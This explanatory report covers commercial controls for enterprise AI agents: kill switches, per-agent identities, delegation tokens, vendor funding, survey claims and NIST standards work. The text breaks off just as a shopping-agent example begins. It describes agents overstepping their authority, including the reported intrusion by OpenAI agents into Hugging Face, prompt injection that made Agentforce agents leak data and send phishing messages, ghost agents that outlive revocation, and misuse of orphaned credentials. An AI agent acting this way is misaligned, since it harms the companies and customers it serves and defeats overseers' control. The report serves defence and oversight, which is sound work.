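# Products for controlling AI agents: kill switches, agent identity and liability attribution

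## What is being sold, and why companies want it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, accounts and other programs. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights. Since at least 2025, security companies and startups have been selling businesses products meant to keep agents under control. The best known is the kill switch, a newer product that stops a chosen agent by cutting off something it needs to act. Other products give each agent its own identity, separate from that of the employee it works for, or keep records that help a company work out who was behind an action. Nearly all public claims about these products come from the companies that sell them, called vendors. The vendor is usually a different company from the developer, which makes the AI model, and the deployer,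 which uses the agent in its business.

### One agent, and the places to stop it

In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps, co-founder of the startup JetStream Security, gives the everyday example of an agent that schedules flights and starts trying to order computers.

Suppose an employee asks that agent to book a seat to Lisbon. The agent's program runs on an endpoint, which is the employee's laptop, a server or a virtual machine. The program sends the request to an AI model, often in the developer's data centre, and the model returns a next step, such as searching the timetable. The program carries out the step, sends back the result and receives another step, until the trip is booked. To pay for the seat, the program needs a credential, a secret or signed token that the travel site accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. The company can also route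 the agent's calls to the model or to its tools through a gateway, a server where software can inspect and block messages.

Now the agent tries to order from the computer shop. Someone can revoke its credential, so that the shop refuses the order, block it at the gateway, so that it gets no further instructions from the model, or end the program on the endpoint. Blocking the gateway may not stop an agent that uses a model stored on the laptop, because that agent may send nothing through a gateway. CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company, points this out while making the case for its own endpoint software.

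Phipps told IT Brew that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop, using up tokens (the units of text by which developers usually charge), than carrying out a cyberattack. His customers worry partly about cost and partly about disruption, since switching off every agent to stop one would also halt those that are working properly.

### Why agents are awkward for a security team

An ordinary program follows steps that its programmers wrote, so a security team can list in advance the access it needs and deny the rest. An agent chooses its steps while it runs. IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026) describes an example from the Dutch startup Kyvvu, in which a company lets an agent read a customer's record and separately lets it send email outside the company. Each permission is sensible on its own, but if the agent reads the record and then emails it out, the data leaks, and a tool that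 checks one action at a time will allow both steps.

The traditional remedy is to give an agent fewer permissions. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions and requiring human approval for consequential actions, according to Market Business News' *Rein Security raises $25 million to protect enterprise AI agents*. This is good advice and requires no licence fees, but it isn't enough when a job needs both permissions, as a customer-service job might.

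Agents that use people's logins cause a different problem. When CrowdStrike (2026) launched its agent-security product in September, it said that agents act "often with the full permissions of the users they serve". If the flight agent works through the employee's own account, the shop's records show that the employee ordered the computers. SC Media's *Rig Security launches with $12 million to manage AI agent identities* describes a startup that addresses this confusion between agent and person in audit logs, the records that a company's systems keep of who did what. Disabling the shared login to stop the agent also locks out the employee. According to ynet Global's *An employee or AI?* (2026), Rig offers to stop the agent and leave the employee working.

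Agents can also start other agents. The flight agent might start a second one to compare hotels and pass it some of its own authority, which is called delegation. Shahar Tal, who runs the identity startup Cyata, says in Biometric Update's *Startup Cyata nets $8.5M in funding* that agents can "spawn instantly" and spread across several workflows with nobody watching. When a company stops the agent at the top, the ones below may keep their credentials and continue running. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, calls these ghost agents. Shadow agents, by contrast, are agents that run in a company without its security team's knowledge. Nexithon Technologies' *AI agents got their own security budget* (2026) repeats a claim by the vendor Reco that it found 21,000 agents missing from the inventory of one Fortune 100 customer. The count doesn't show how many of those agents were doing anything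 risky, and it comes from a company that sells agent inventories.

### How the market arose

Backup companies were the first to enter this market. Rubrik introduced a tool for reversing agents' mistakes in August 2025. By March 2026, Veeam had a rival product, and Cohesity had partnered with the monitoring company Datadog and the workflow-software company ServiceNow to detect unexpected changes to data and restore an earlier copy. This chronology comes from *When AI agents go rogue, vendors race to build the kill switch* (2026), an AI-generated article from The Daily Perspective, which has since closed, so the August date in particular could use a better source.

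The kill switches followed in summer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. JetStream launched its AI Kill Switch soon afterwards, on 27 July, and cited the intrusion as a reason to buy it, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026). Straiker, another startup, announced its Agentic Kill Switch on 4 August. Its announcement, *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), also cites the Hugging Face intrusion but calls it "a controlled test", although the intrusion was real.

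CrowdStrike announced a kill switch on 3 November 2026, about three months after JetStream and Straiker had each begun advertising one. It had sold a detection product for AI since December 2025 and relaunched an expanded version as Falcon Guardian on 1 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). That month its product chief, AJ Shipley, told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch yet, at least in the form customers might expect. When the kill switch was announced, customers could use it only to block an agent's access to its models at a gateway. Controls on endpoints, cloud systems and identities were still in development, EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, nevertheless told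 CNBC that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

The large cloud companies host agents and also sell products for controlling them. Google has an Agent Gateway and an Agent Registry, and CrowdStrike has extended its own software into them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian for AI agents*. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the companies with some way to block an agent. Insurance and certification are a smaller market, and AIUC, a startup that offers both, is an early entrant.

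| Category | What sellers promise | Who sells it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | To tell agents from employees, tie each agent to a human owner and, in some products, give it a credential of its own | Startups: Rig Security, Cyata. Security firms: CrowdStrike. Cloud providers: Microsoft, Google | SC Media, Biometric Update, SiliconANGLE, TechRadar, Mitchell |
| Detection | To notice when an agent leaves its task or breaks a policy | Startups: Rein Security, Kyvvu, Straiker. Security firms: CrowdStrike. Cloud providers: Microsoft | Market Business News, IO+, Straiker, SiliconANGLE, The Indian Express |
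| Stopping | To halt one agent on command or automatically | Startups: JetStream, Straiker, Trust3 AI. Security firms: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco. Cloud providers: Microsoft | TechRadar |
| Recovery | To put back data that an agent deleted or corrupted | Backup firms: Cohesity, Rubrik, Veeam | The Daily Perspective |
| Records | To show what an agent did, when, and on whose authority | Startups: JetStream, Kyvvu. Security firms: CrowdStrike | Help Net Security, IO+, CrowdStrike |
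| Insurance or certification | To pay for some losses, or to attest that an agent meets a standard | Startups: AIUC | — |

The categories overlap. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is by name an identity product, but TechRadar lists it with the kill switches. This makes sense because an agent without a valid identity can't log in to anything. One vendor may also need several pieces of software to cover one category. Evoke Security (2026), a small startup, uses a sensor on the endpoint for agents that run locally, a browser extension for agents inside web applications, and a proxy (a relay much like a gateway) for agents a company has built into its own systems. A buyer comparing two "kill switches" could therefore be comparing software that runs in quite different places.

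### The money

Straiker raised $64 million in a Series A, an early investment round meant to finance growth. *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported the round on 30 June, so investors had committed before the Hugging Face affair made the subject famous. Rig Security launched publicly on 29 September with $12 million in funding. The same morning, Reco added $55 million, bringing its total to $140 million, according to Nexithon Technologies. Rein Security followed with $25 million on 8 October. Kyvvu raised a smaller sum, €1 million, in August.

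Investment reflects what investors expect, but it is weak evidence that a product works or even sells. Rein, for example, reported that its revenue had grown eightfold since January, but Market Business News noted that the company disclosed neither its revenue nor its number of customers, so its revenue may still be small.

The larger sums are in acquisitions, and CrowdStrike is the busiest buyer in view:

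- Pangea, which makes guardrails for AI applications, in September 2025, for a reported $260 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025).
- SGNL, an identity company, in January 2026, at $740 million, according to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Acquires SGNL for $740 Million to Thwart AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).
- Fiddler AI, which monitors what agents do and tries to explain why, in a deal announced in November 2026, for about $400 million.
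- Dreadnode, which attacks models and agents in order to find their weaknesses, announced at the same time, for about $95 million.

The last two prices come from the Wall Street Journal. *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike disclosed no terms and expects both deals to close by the end of January 2027. The four deals total about $1.5 billion over fourteen months. Almost all of that went on controlling what agents can reach, monitoring what they do and testing them beforehand, rather than on stopping them, which suggests that the kill switch itself costs relatively little.

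Other security firms have also made acquisitions. Greg Otto of CyberScoop lists Check Point's purchase of Lakera, Zscaler's of SplxAI, and Veeam's of Securiti AI for $1.7 billion. The line between startups and incumbents was already blurry in this market. CrowdStrike, for example, has invested in Rig, which sells through CrowdStrike's marketplace.

For the size of the whole market, press coverage tends to lead back to one forecast. Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimated in August that spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Its 2026 figure breaks down as follows:

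| Segment | 2026 spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 |
| AI usage control | 433 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 |
| AI gateways | 251 |
| Other | 1,368 |
| Total | 2,835 |

"Other" is 48% of the total, and none of the named segments is agent control. Gartner's definition covers software that protects AI models, applications and a company's use of AI, but excludes security products that only use AI to catch attackers, according to Okoone's *The $4.8 billion AI-security forecast points to a changing security architecture*. A vendor who quotes $4.8 billion as the market for kill switches and agent identity is therefore using a figure for a wider market, and the published breakdown doesn't show how much wider.

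Software Strategies Blog gives Gartner's estimate for all information-security spending in 2026 as $247.5 billion, and securing AI accounts for only a little over 1% of that. BriefGlance's *AI Security Market to Hit $8B, Igniting New Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2026) reports that a second research firm, Dell'Oro, forecasts nearly $8 billion by 2030 for a category it calls AI systems security. Gartner expects roughly that much by 2028. The gap may be partly due to the firms defining their categories differently, and not only to Dell'Oro being more cautious about growth.

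### How many companies can't stop an agent?

Two survey figures are cited as evidence that companies need these products. Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, reported from a survey in April and May 2026 that 35% of organisations could not shut down a rogue agent. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, reported from a survey of 225 security leaders that 60% lacked the basic controls to stop a misbehaving agent quickly. Wondrasek, who cites both figures on a software consultancy's blog, calls Writer's method unverified and gives no sample size for its survey, but treats the Kiteworks figure as corroboration.

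Being unable to stop an agent at all is different from being unable to stop it rapidly, and a company could easily have only the second problem. If Kiteworks had drawn its 225 respondents at random from all companies, the margin of error on the 60% figure would be about six percentage points either way, but vendors' surveys seldom sample that way. Both sponsors also sell products that worried executives might buy.

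IT Brew reports on a third vendor survey, by the monitoring company WanAware. Nine in ten of the IT leaders who answered were confident of finding a rogue agent, but just 26% believed they could work out its impact within minutes. WanAware's respondents may have been better prepared than Kiteworks'. The difference may also be mostly due to wording, since people may answer a question about their own competence more generously than one about a list of controls.

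The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has asked organisations about API keys, the credentials with which one program identifies itself to another. Nexithon Technologies reports the result as 20%, but describes this both as the share of organisations that can revoke a key on request and as the share with a formal process for doing so. These differ, because a firm with no formal process may still have an engineer who can revoke a key. The formal-process reading seems safer because it claims less, but even that result is worrying for anyone who plans to stop an agent by revoking its key.

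Straiker's own researchers attacked companies' agents in test environments and reported that the agents exceeded their intended authority in 85% of successful attack scenarios. This figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, which a buyer would want to know first.

The evidence suggests that many companies doubt they could stop an agent promptly, but I wouldn't put a percentage on it.

### Preventing harm, satisfying an auditor, shifting blame

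A company might buy one of these products to prevent harm, to satisfy an auditor or regulator, or to have somebody else to blame. JetStream's launch pitch appeals to all three motives. Its chief executive, Raj Rajamani, promises that a customer can stop one faulty system while "everything else keeps running." The company also offers boards and auditors proof that a person can halt an AI system on demand. Its time-stamped records are supposed to give the customer "a defensible account" after an incident.

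Preventing harm is the most demanding of these aims because it depends on acting in time. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga accepts Kurtz's view that good brakes let a company go faster, but objects that the driver still has to know when to brake. (Mitiga is also a vendor and has its own reasons for stressing detection.) CrowdStrike advertises that an authorised administrator triggers its switch. An administrator can stop an agent that is slowly running up a bill, but would be too late to stop one that deletes a database in ten seconds. TechRadar reports that Trust3 AI's switch can fire automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. This is faster but risks halting agents that were doing nothing wrong.

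Auditors ask for evidence that a control exists and that a named person can use it. A human trigger and a log can supply that evidence even if nobody has ever stopped a real agent in time. Vendors also emphasise regulation. JetStream claims, in a launch statement carried by Help Net Security, that the EU AI Act already requires companies to be able to shut down high-risk AI safely. But the EU had just postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, in an amendment that took effect on the day of JetStream's launch, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Gartner adds to the pressure by predicting that manual compliance work on AI will expose 75% of regulated organisations to fines above 5% of global revenue through 2027, according to IT-Online's *AI will take over half of all cybersecurity incident responses by 2028*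 (2026). The figure is given without a derivation, and it's hard to see where one would come from.

The products establish attribution, meaning which agent, person and company an action came from. Attribution can help determine liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, but doesn't settle it. Kurtz told his Barcelona audience that a company can't say "The model did it" when a regulator or its own board asks what happened, and he presented Fiddler's technology as a flight recorder. But the records can also implicate the customer. JetStream's system links every agent to an individual product owner inside the customer's company, so the trail leads towards the customer's own staff. Shipley, asked about CrowdStrike's products in September, likewise placed accountability with the customer. If the log shows an alert at nine o'clock and an administrator who pressed the switch at noon, the injured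 party's lawyers could cite the delay as evidence against the company.

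## Giving an agent its own identity

A log can single out the flight agent only if the agent has its own identity. Companies often give an agent a key that several programs share, or an employee's login, because both are quick to set up. Identity vendors sell a separate identity for each agent, made up of a record that describes the agent and a credential that only that agent uses.

| | Shared key | Borrowed employee login | Separate agent identity |
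|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | Some program with the key made the request | The employee made the request | This agent made the request |
| What the agent can reach | Everything the key opens, often a whole service | Everything the employee can reach | What the company granted this agent |
| What the company can shut off | The key, along with every program that uses it | The login, along with the employee | This agent alone |

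*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises both shortcuts. Anyone who finds an API key can use it, and developers leave keys in configuration files and logs. An agent using a borrowed login undermines non-repudiation, a company's ability to show later that a particular person approved an action. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credential and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Some of the public comments the post draws on, including SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), came from companies that build identity software, but the case against shared keys is decades old and doesn't depend on them.

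NHI Mgmt Group, which sells training in managing the identities of software, draws on a blog post by the vendor Wing Security to argue that accountability requires distinct identities and that a kill switch is a last resort that usually comes too late. The group is right about accountability but underestimates the kill switch, because an administrator can end a program on a laptop no matter whose login it was using.

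Researchers proposed identities for agents before these products existed. After an AI system causes an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. To address these problems, *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggested attaching an identifier to a running instance of a system, with information that other people could look up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) described how a person could grant an agent limited authority that other systems can check, by extending widely used login standards. A company managing its own agents has an easier task, since it controls the agents, the systems they log in to and the rules about who may do what.

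### From registration to retirement

The flight agent can't get an identity until the company knows that the agent exists. Some platforms set up identities from the start. Microsoft's agent-building service, Foundry, does this automatically when a developer creates the first agent in a project. To find shadow agents, the company needs discovery software, which scans its cloud accounts, applications and login systems and registers what it finds. A useful record would include a fixed identifier, a readable name and the agent's purpose, but it's unsettled how much else should be included. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which details are essential and whether they should stay fixed or change with the task.

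Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between an owner, who looks after setup and credentials, and a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides when to retire it. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether every agent must have a sponsor. The edition for its Chinese cloud requires at least one, while the page that defines agent identities makes a sponsor optional. A buyer could find out by trying to create an agent without one. When a sponsor leaves or changes jobs, Microsoft can transfer the role automatically. The agent then still has a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor may know nothing about what it does.

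The agent then needs a credential, preferably one that expires within minutes or hours. NIST observes that companies often run short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too. A permanent key for the flight agent would still give access to the booking system long after the employee's trip to Lisbon.

Permissions are harder to get right, because the company can't predict every step the agent will take. Booth and colleagues list this problem among their open questions. The agent can ask a person whenever it needs more access, but NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. An agent could also ask its user for a password, but it would then be logging in as the user instead of under its own identity.

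Biometric Update's *Alarm sounds on agentic governance as rapid deployment creates security gaps* reports on a survey by the identity vendor Delinea, in which 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents may access. Only about half checked access against that policy in real time. I find the gap plausible, but a figure as high as 99.7% makes me suspicious of the sample or the wording, and Delinea sells real-time checks.

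When the credential expires, the agent's software requests another. This is a good time for the company to check that the agent is still on the register, that its sponsor still works there and that the task is unfinished. If a check fails, the company withholds the new credential, and the agent loses access without anyone having to find and revoke a key. In an emergency the company can revoke the identity early, though a token the agent already holds may keep working for a while.

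An agent that nobody uses should eventually lose its identity. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a policy in preview that notifies the owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The company therefore has a year to restore a disabled agent if it still needs it. The agent may also have accounts in other software. Booth and colleagues suggest managing these with SCIM, a standard that lets one system create, update and remove accounts in another.

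### How one agent passes authority to another

Suppose the flight agent, working for an employee named Ana, starts a hotel agent to compare rooms. The company's booking system should be able to check that the hotel agent is acting for Ana and that it is allowed to look at rooms but not pay for them.

The usual tool is OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screen that asks whether an app may read your calendar. If you agree, an authorization server gives the app a token for that purpose, and the app never sees your password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extended the standard so that a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 8693. The document predates today's AI agents, and its examples involve ordinary services calling one another.

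Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Ana, so the booking system can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the token identifies both Ana, as the subject whose authority it carries, and the agent, as the actor. To get a delegation token, a program sends the authorization server a subject token representing Ana and an actor token representing the agent. The server validates both, applies the company's policy and may issue a combined token. Ana's own token can include a `may_act` field that lists who may act for her, so the server can check whether the agent is listed.

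In the invented example below, the company's agent platform runs both agents and makes the token exchanges. At 09:00 it obtains a token for the flight agent. At 09:05 it exchanges that token and the hotel agent's own credential for a narrower token.

| Field | Meaning | Flight agent's token | Hotel agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Server that issued the token | `login.company.example` | `login.company.example` |
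| `sub` | Person whose authority the token carries | `ana@company.example` | `ana@company.example` |
| `act` | Agent now acting | `flight-agent-17` | `hotel-agent-4`, with `flight-agent-17` nested inside |
| `client_id` | Registered program that requested the token | `agent-platform` | `agent-platform` |
| `aud` | System that should accept the token | `booking.company.example` | `booking.company.example` |
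| `scope` | Permissions | `flights:search flights:book hotels:search` | `hotels:search` |
| `exp` | Expiry (in a real token, a count of seconds) | 09:30 | 09:10 |

The nesting in the hotel agent's token looks like this:

```
"sub": "ana@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "hotel-agent-4",
  "act": { "sub": "flight-agent-17" }
}
```

Ana remains the subject of both tokens because both agents act on her authority. The number of permissions drops from three to one, and the lifetime from thirty minutes to five. If the hotel agent tries to book a room, the booking system refuses because the token doesn't include that permission. The flight agent couldn't pass it on because it never had it. The computer shop will also reject both tokens if it checks the `aud` field.

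The platform shouldn't let the hotel agent see the flight agent's token. An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it, so the hotel agent could use the flight agent's broader token to book flights.

RFC 8693 does not require a new token to carry less authority than the one it was exchanged for. It suggests limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leaves the decision to the authorization server, so a badly configured server could give the hotel agent more permissions than the flight agent had. The actor token is also optional. A product can omit it, still conform to the standard, and produce tokens in which Ana appears to do everything herself. If a vendor says its product "supports token exchange", a buyer should therefore ask to see a decoded token.

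Under the standard, the booking system must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors in the chain of names as background information. So if the company suspends the flight agent at 09:06, the booking system can't refuse the hotel agent on the grounds that the flight agent started it. Revoking the flight agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the hotel agent's either, because the exchange doesn't tightly link the two. This is one way to end up with a ghost agent. A company can link the tokens itself, and if it doesn't, short token lifetimes limit the damage. Here the hotel agent loses access at 09:10 unless the platform renews its token.

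Scopes are also coarse, so the flight agent could use `flights:book` to reserve ten first-class seats. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for finer permissions that could include a price limit. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to help narrow authority as agents pass it along.

### What a credential proves

Before asking for the hotel agent's token, the platform has to establish that the program really is the hotel agent. Workload identity addresses this. A workload is a running piece of software, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads. Booth and colleagues consider SPIFFE and SPIRE, a program that implements it, as one way to identify agents.

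An administrator first registers a name, such as `spiffe://company.example/hotel-agent`, and the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as running from a particular software image under a particular system account. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE software on the same machine. SPIRE looks up facts about the program and, if they match the conditions, supplies a short-lived certificate with a matching private key. SPIRE replaces both before they expire, so the developer doesn't have to put a password in a configuration file.

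To log in, the agent signs fresh data with the private key, and the other system verifies the signature using the certificate, which proves that the agent controls the key. If the company trusts SPIRE and the underlying machine, it can also infer that the agent met the conditions when it received the certificate. An ordinary OAuth token proves less, since a thief can use a copy. NIST recommends DPoP, an extension that ties a token to a private key so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

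None of this identifies the model. SPIRE checks the agent's program, but the model often runs somewhere else. If the company switches the agent to a cheaper model, the agent's existing certificate can remain valid. The company could write the model's name in the agent's record, but its accuracy would depend on whoever keeps the record up to date.

A valid credential also doesn't show what an agent intends to do, or whether someone has manipulated it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. NHI Mgmt Group lists a 2026 case involving Agentforce, the agent product of the software company Salesforce. Three flaws, since fixed, let malicious instructions in sales enquiries make agents leak customer data and send phishing messages under the agent's own identity, which a check of credentials alone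 would not have caught.

Giving the agent a different credential for each system doesn't prevent this. Biometric Update reports that researchers at the security company Lasso described a weakness called IdentityMesh, in which an agent connected to several systems in effect merges its identities on them. An attacker who plants text in one system can then use the agent to reach the others. NIST warns that an agent could also find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access, in which case the log would probably show the credential's former owner.

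### What four vendors offer

Microsoft publishes the most detail. It describes Entra Agent ID, part of its Entra identity service, as generally available, and HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026) dates the release to 1 May 2026. According to EntraDiff, Microsoft has been automatically moving agents built in its Copilot Studio to the new identities since September. Some controls around the product are still in preview, including the inactivity policy and another that can require a minimum number of sponsors.

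An agent identity in Microsoft Entra has no credential of its own. The credential belongs to a blueprint, a template for all agents of one kind, and the blueprint obtains tokens for each agent. In Microsoft's example, a company runs a sales assistant for each region, all made from one blueprint, so an administrator can disable every sales assistant at once. But someone who stole the blueprint's credential could presumably obtain tokens for all the agents made from it. Agents also inherit permissions granted to their blueprint, so a company that wants narrow permissions for one agent has to grant them to that agent directly.

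Companies can share a blueprint, but each agent identity works only inside the company that created it. EntraDiff records a warning that disabling a shared blueprint everywhere can break agents at other companies.

When an agent works for a signed-in user, as in Ana's case, the token identifies the user as subject and the agent as actor. Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether to allow a sign-in, applies its rules to the subject. According to EntraDiff, a rule aimed at agents therefore doesn't cover an agent acting on a user's behalf. An administrator could block the flight agent by name and find it still working with Ana's delegated authority. Microsoft's separate policy template for agents acting on behalf of users avoids this, but administrators have to know to use it.

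Some older systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft can give the agent a second account that looks like an employee's. This brings back some of the earlier confusion between agents and people. Microsoft says that requests from such an account appear as a user's in the activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services. An investigator has to match those requests against the sign-in logs, which have a filter for agents, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*.

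Companies can use Entra Agent ID for agents hosted by Amazon and Google too. One method is a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the agent and fetches its tokens. The access rules cost extra. According to EntraDiff, the requirements include either Microsoft 365 E7 or an Agent 365 licence combined with certain other plans.

The security company RSA aims RSA Agent ID at governments, banks and operators of critical infrastructure. RSA claims the product discovers, secures and governs agents throughout their lifecycle. Its chief executive, Greg Nelson, says it applies the same discipline to agents that RSA has long applied to human access. Biometric Update's coverage of the launch leaves out how the product issues credentials and what happens when one agent starts another, so it gives buyers little to compare with Entra.

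Okta, best known for managing employee logins, has pressed NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) groups it with organisations that favour unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Okta's public position is some evidence of where it wants the market to go, but it doesn't show that its agent product can already do these things. I'd ask Okta and RSA where the agent's secret is kept, whether a token shows both the person and the agent, and whether disabling an agent also disables any agents it started. Microsoft's documentation is fairly clear on the first two questions, but I'd ask Microsoft the third as well.

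Cyata focused on finding agents that companies already had. When it launched in 2025, the startup said its software scanned cloud services and identity systems, matched agents to human owners, tracked their activity and locked down unauthorised ones, according to Biometric Update. It could also require an agent to explain its reasoning as it worked. These explanations may help an investigator, but a model generates them, and a manipulated model could generate a convincing one.

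Check Point, a large Israeli security company, bought Cyata in February 2026, according to the startup database Startupim, about seven months after Cyata raised $8.5 million. Startupim lists 12 employees at Cyata. Check Point didn't disclose the price, but CRN's *Check Point Acquires Three Startups For AI Security, MSP Expansion* cites an estimate of $150 million combined for Cyata and another startup, Cyclops Security. Check Point's announcement emphasised Cyata's ability to discover agents on endpoints and in online software. Customers who want Cyata's original lockdown features should check that they are still available.

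### Standards in late 2026

These products draw on standards that companies have used for years, but there is no settled way to apply them to agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute, organisations that wrote to NIST broadly agreed that its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper proposed a project to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. Booth and colleagues were considering standards including OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents connect to tools. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, reported more than 600 formal responses to the paper and still called the demonstration project "planned". By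 mid-November NIST had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis. NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, now calls the software "SI agents", short for super intelligence, on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Until the guide exists, a vendor can claim to follow NIST's general identity guidelines, but not a NIST guide to agent identity.

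The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, maintains OpenID Connect, which lets one system confirm to another who has logged in. The institute's summary of the filings puts the foundation in the same group as Okta. NIST also points to the foundation's AuthZEN specification, which gives software a common way to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action. A company could use something like this to keep its rules for agents in one place while buying gateways and applications from several vendors.

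People at the IETF are trying to fill the gaps in token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating a chain of delegation over several exchanges. The draft, dated June, defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Six is a lot for a document about interoperability, but the choice is useful because a company may want proof that Ana authorised the hotel agent without showing every supplier the names of its internal agents.

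*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that products describe actors in different ways. As in Ana's example, the draft separates the registered program (`client_id`), the person whose authority it uses (`sub`) and the party now acting (`act`). It also adds a label for the type of actor, so that a receiving system could tell an AI agent from an ordinary service. McGuinness argues that without common rules, companies have to rely on proprietary conventions. Software from one vendor might then be unable to read a chain like Ana's if another vendor's software recorded it.

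Both drafts are individual proposals and lack the standing of RFC 8693. IETF drafts expire after about six months unless someone renews them. The April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November, and the June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues is due to expire on 17 December.

Even if NIST finishes its guide, the guide will at first cover only agents that a company runs itself. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources to a possible later stage.

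## Checking agents that arrive from outside

Online shops can't wait for NIST's later stage, because their customers' agents are already visiting. The shops didn't issue these agents and can't shut them down, so they can only decide whether to answer the agents' requests. Several companies sell help with that decision under the name "know your agent", after "know your customer", the identity checks that banks carry out on new clients.

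A shop can lose money by turning away a legitimate agent or by letting in a malicious one. Forestell (2025) points out in *From bot to buyer* that merchants have spent decades tuning their fraud systems to catch visitors that don't behave like people. A shop can therefore easily turn away an agent acting for a paying customer. Forestell, Visa's product chief, also reports that transactions started by malicious bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Those figures don't separate AI agents from other bots.

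### Telling an agent from a person

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by IP address and User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why neither works well for agents. Anyone can copy a User-Agent, and an agent that drives an ordinary browser may present itself as that browser so that pages display properly. The IP address often belongs to a cloud company that rents out its machines, so it gives little information about who is using them.

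Vouched, an identity-verification company in Seattle, sells software that classifies visits to a website. According to its product page, *Know Your Agent*, the software uses over 1,000 signals to sort visits into people, AI agents, bots and cases with too little data to judge, and scores its confidence in each result out of 100. Bots here are crawlers or scrapers, such as the one Google uses to index the web. A shop can set a policy to allow, challenge, block or redirect each class, and try it on real traffic before enforcing it. The trial matters because the classifications are estimates and Vouched gives no error rates with its scores.

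An agent can remove much of the guesswork by signing its requests. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard by Meunier and Major, describes how. An IETF working group has adopted it, so it is further along than the individual proposals for delegation tokens. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google, both of which have a commercial interest in agent traffic. Cloudflare relays traffic between many websites and their visitors and sells protection against bots.

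### One purchase, signature by signature

Suppose Ana tells a shopping agent to buy her a suitcase for at most €120, then goes into a meeting. The agent uses Web Bot Auth to identify itself to the shop and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to prove that Ana authorised the purchase. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, sets out the payment steps.

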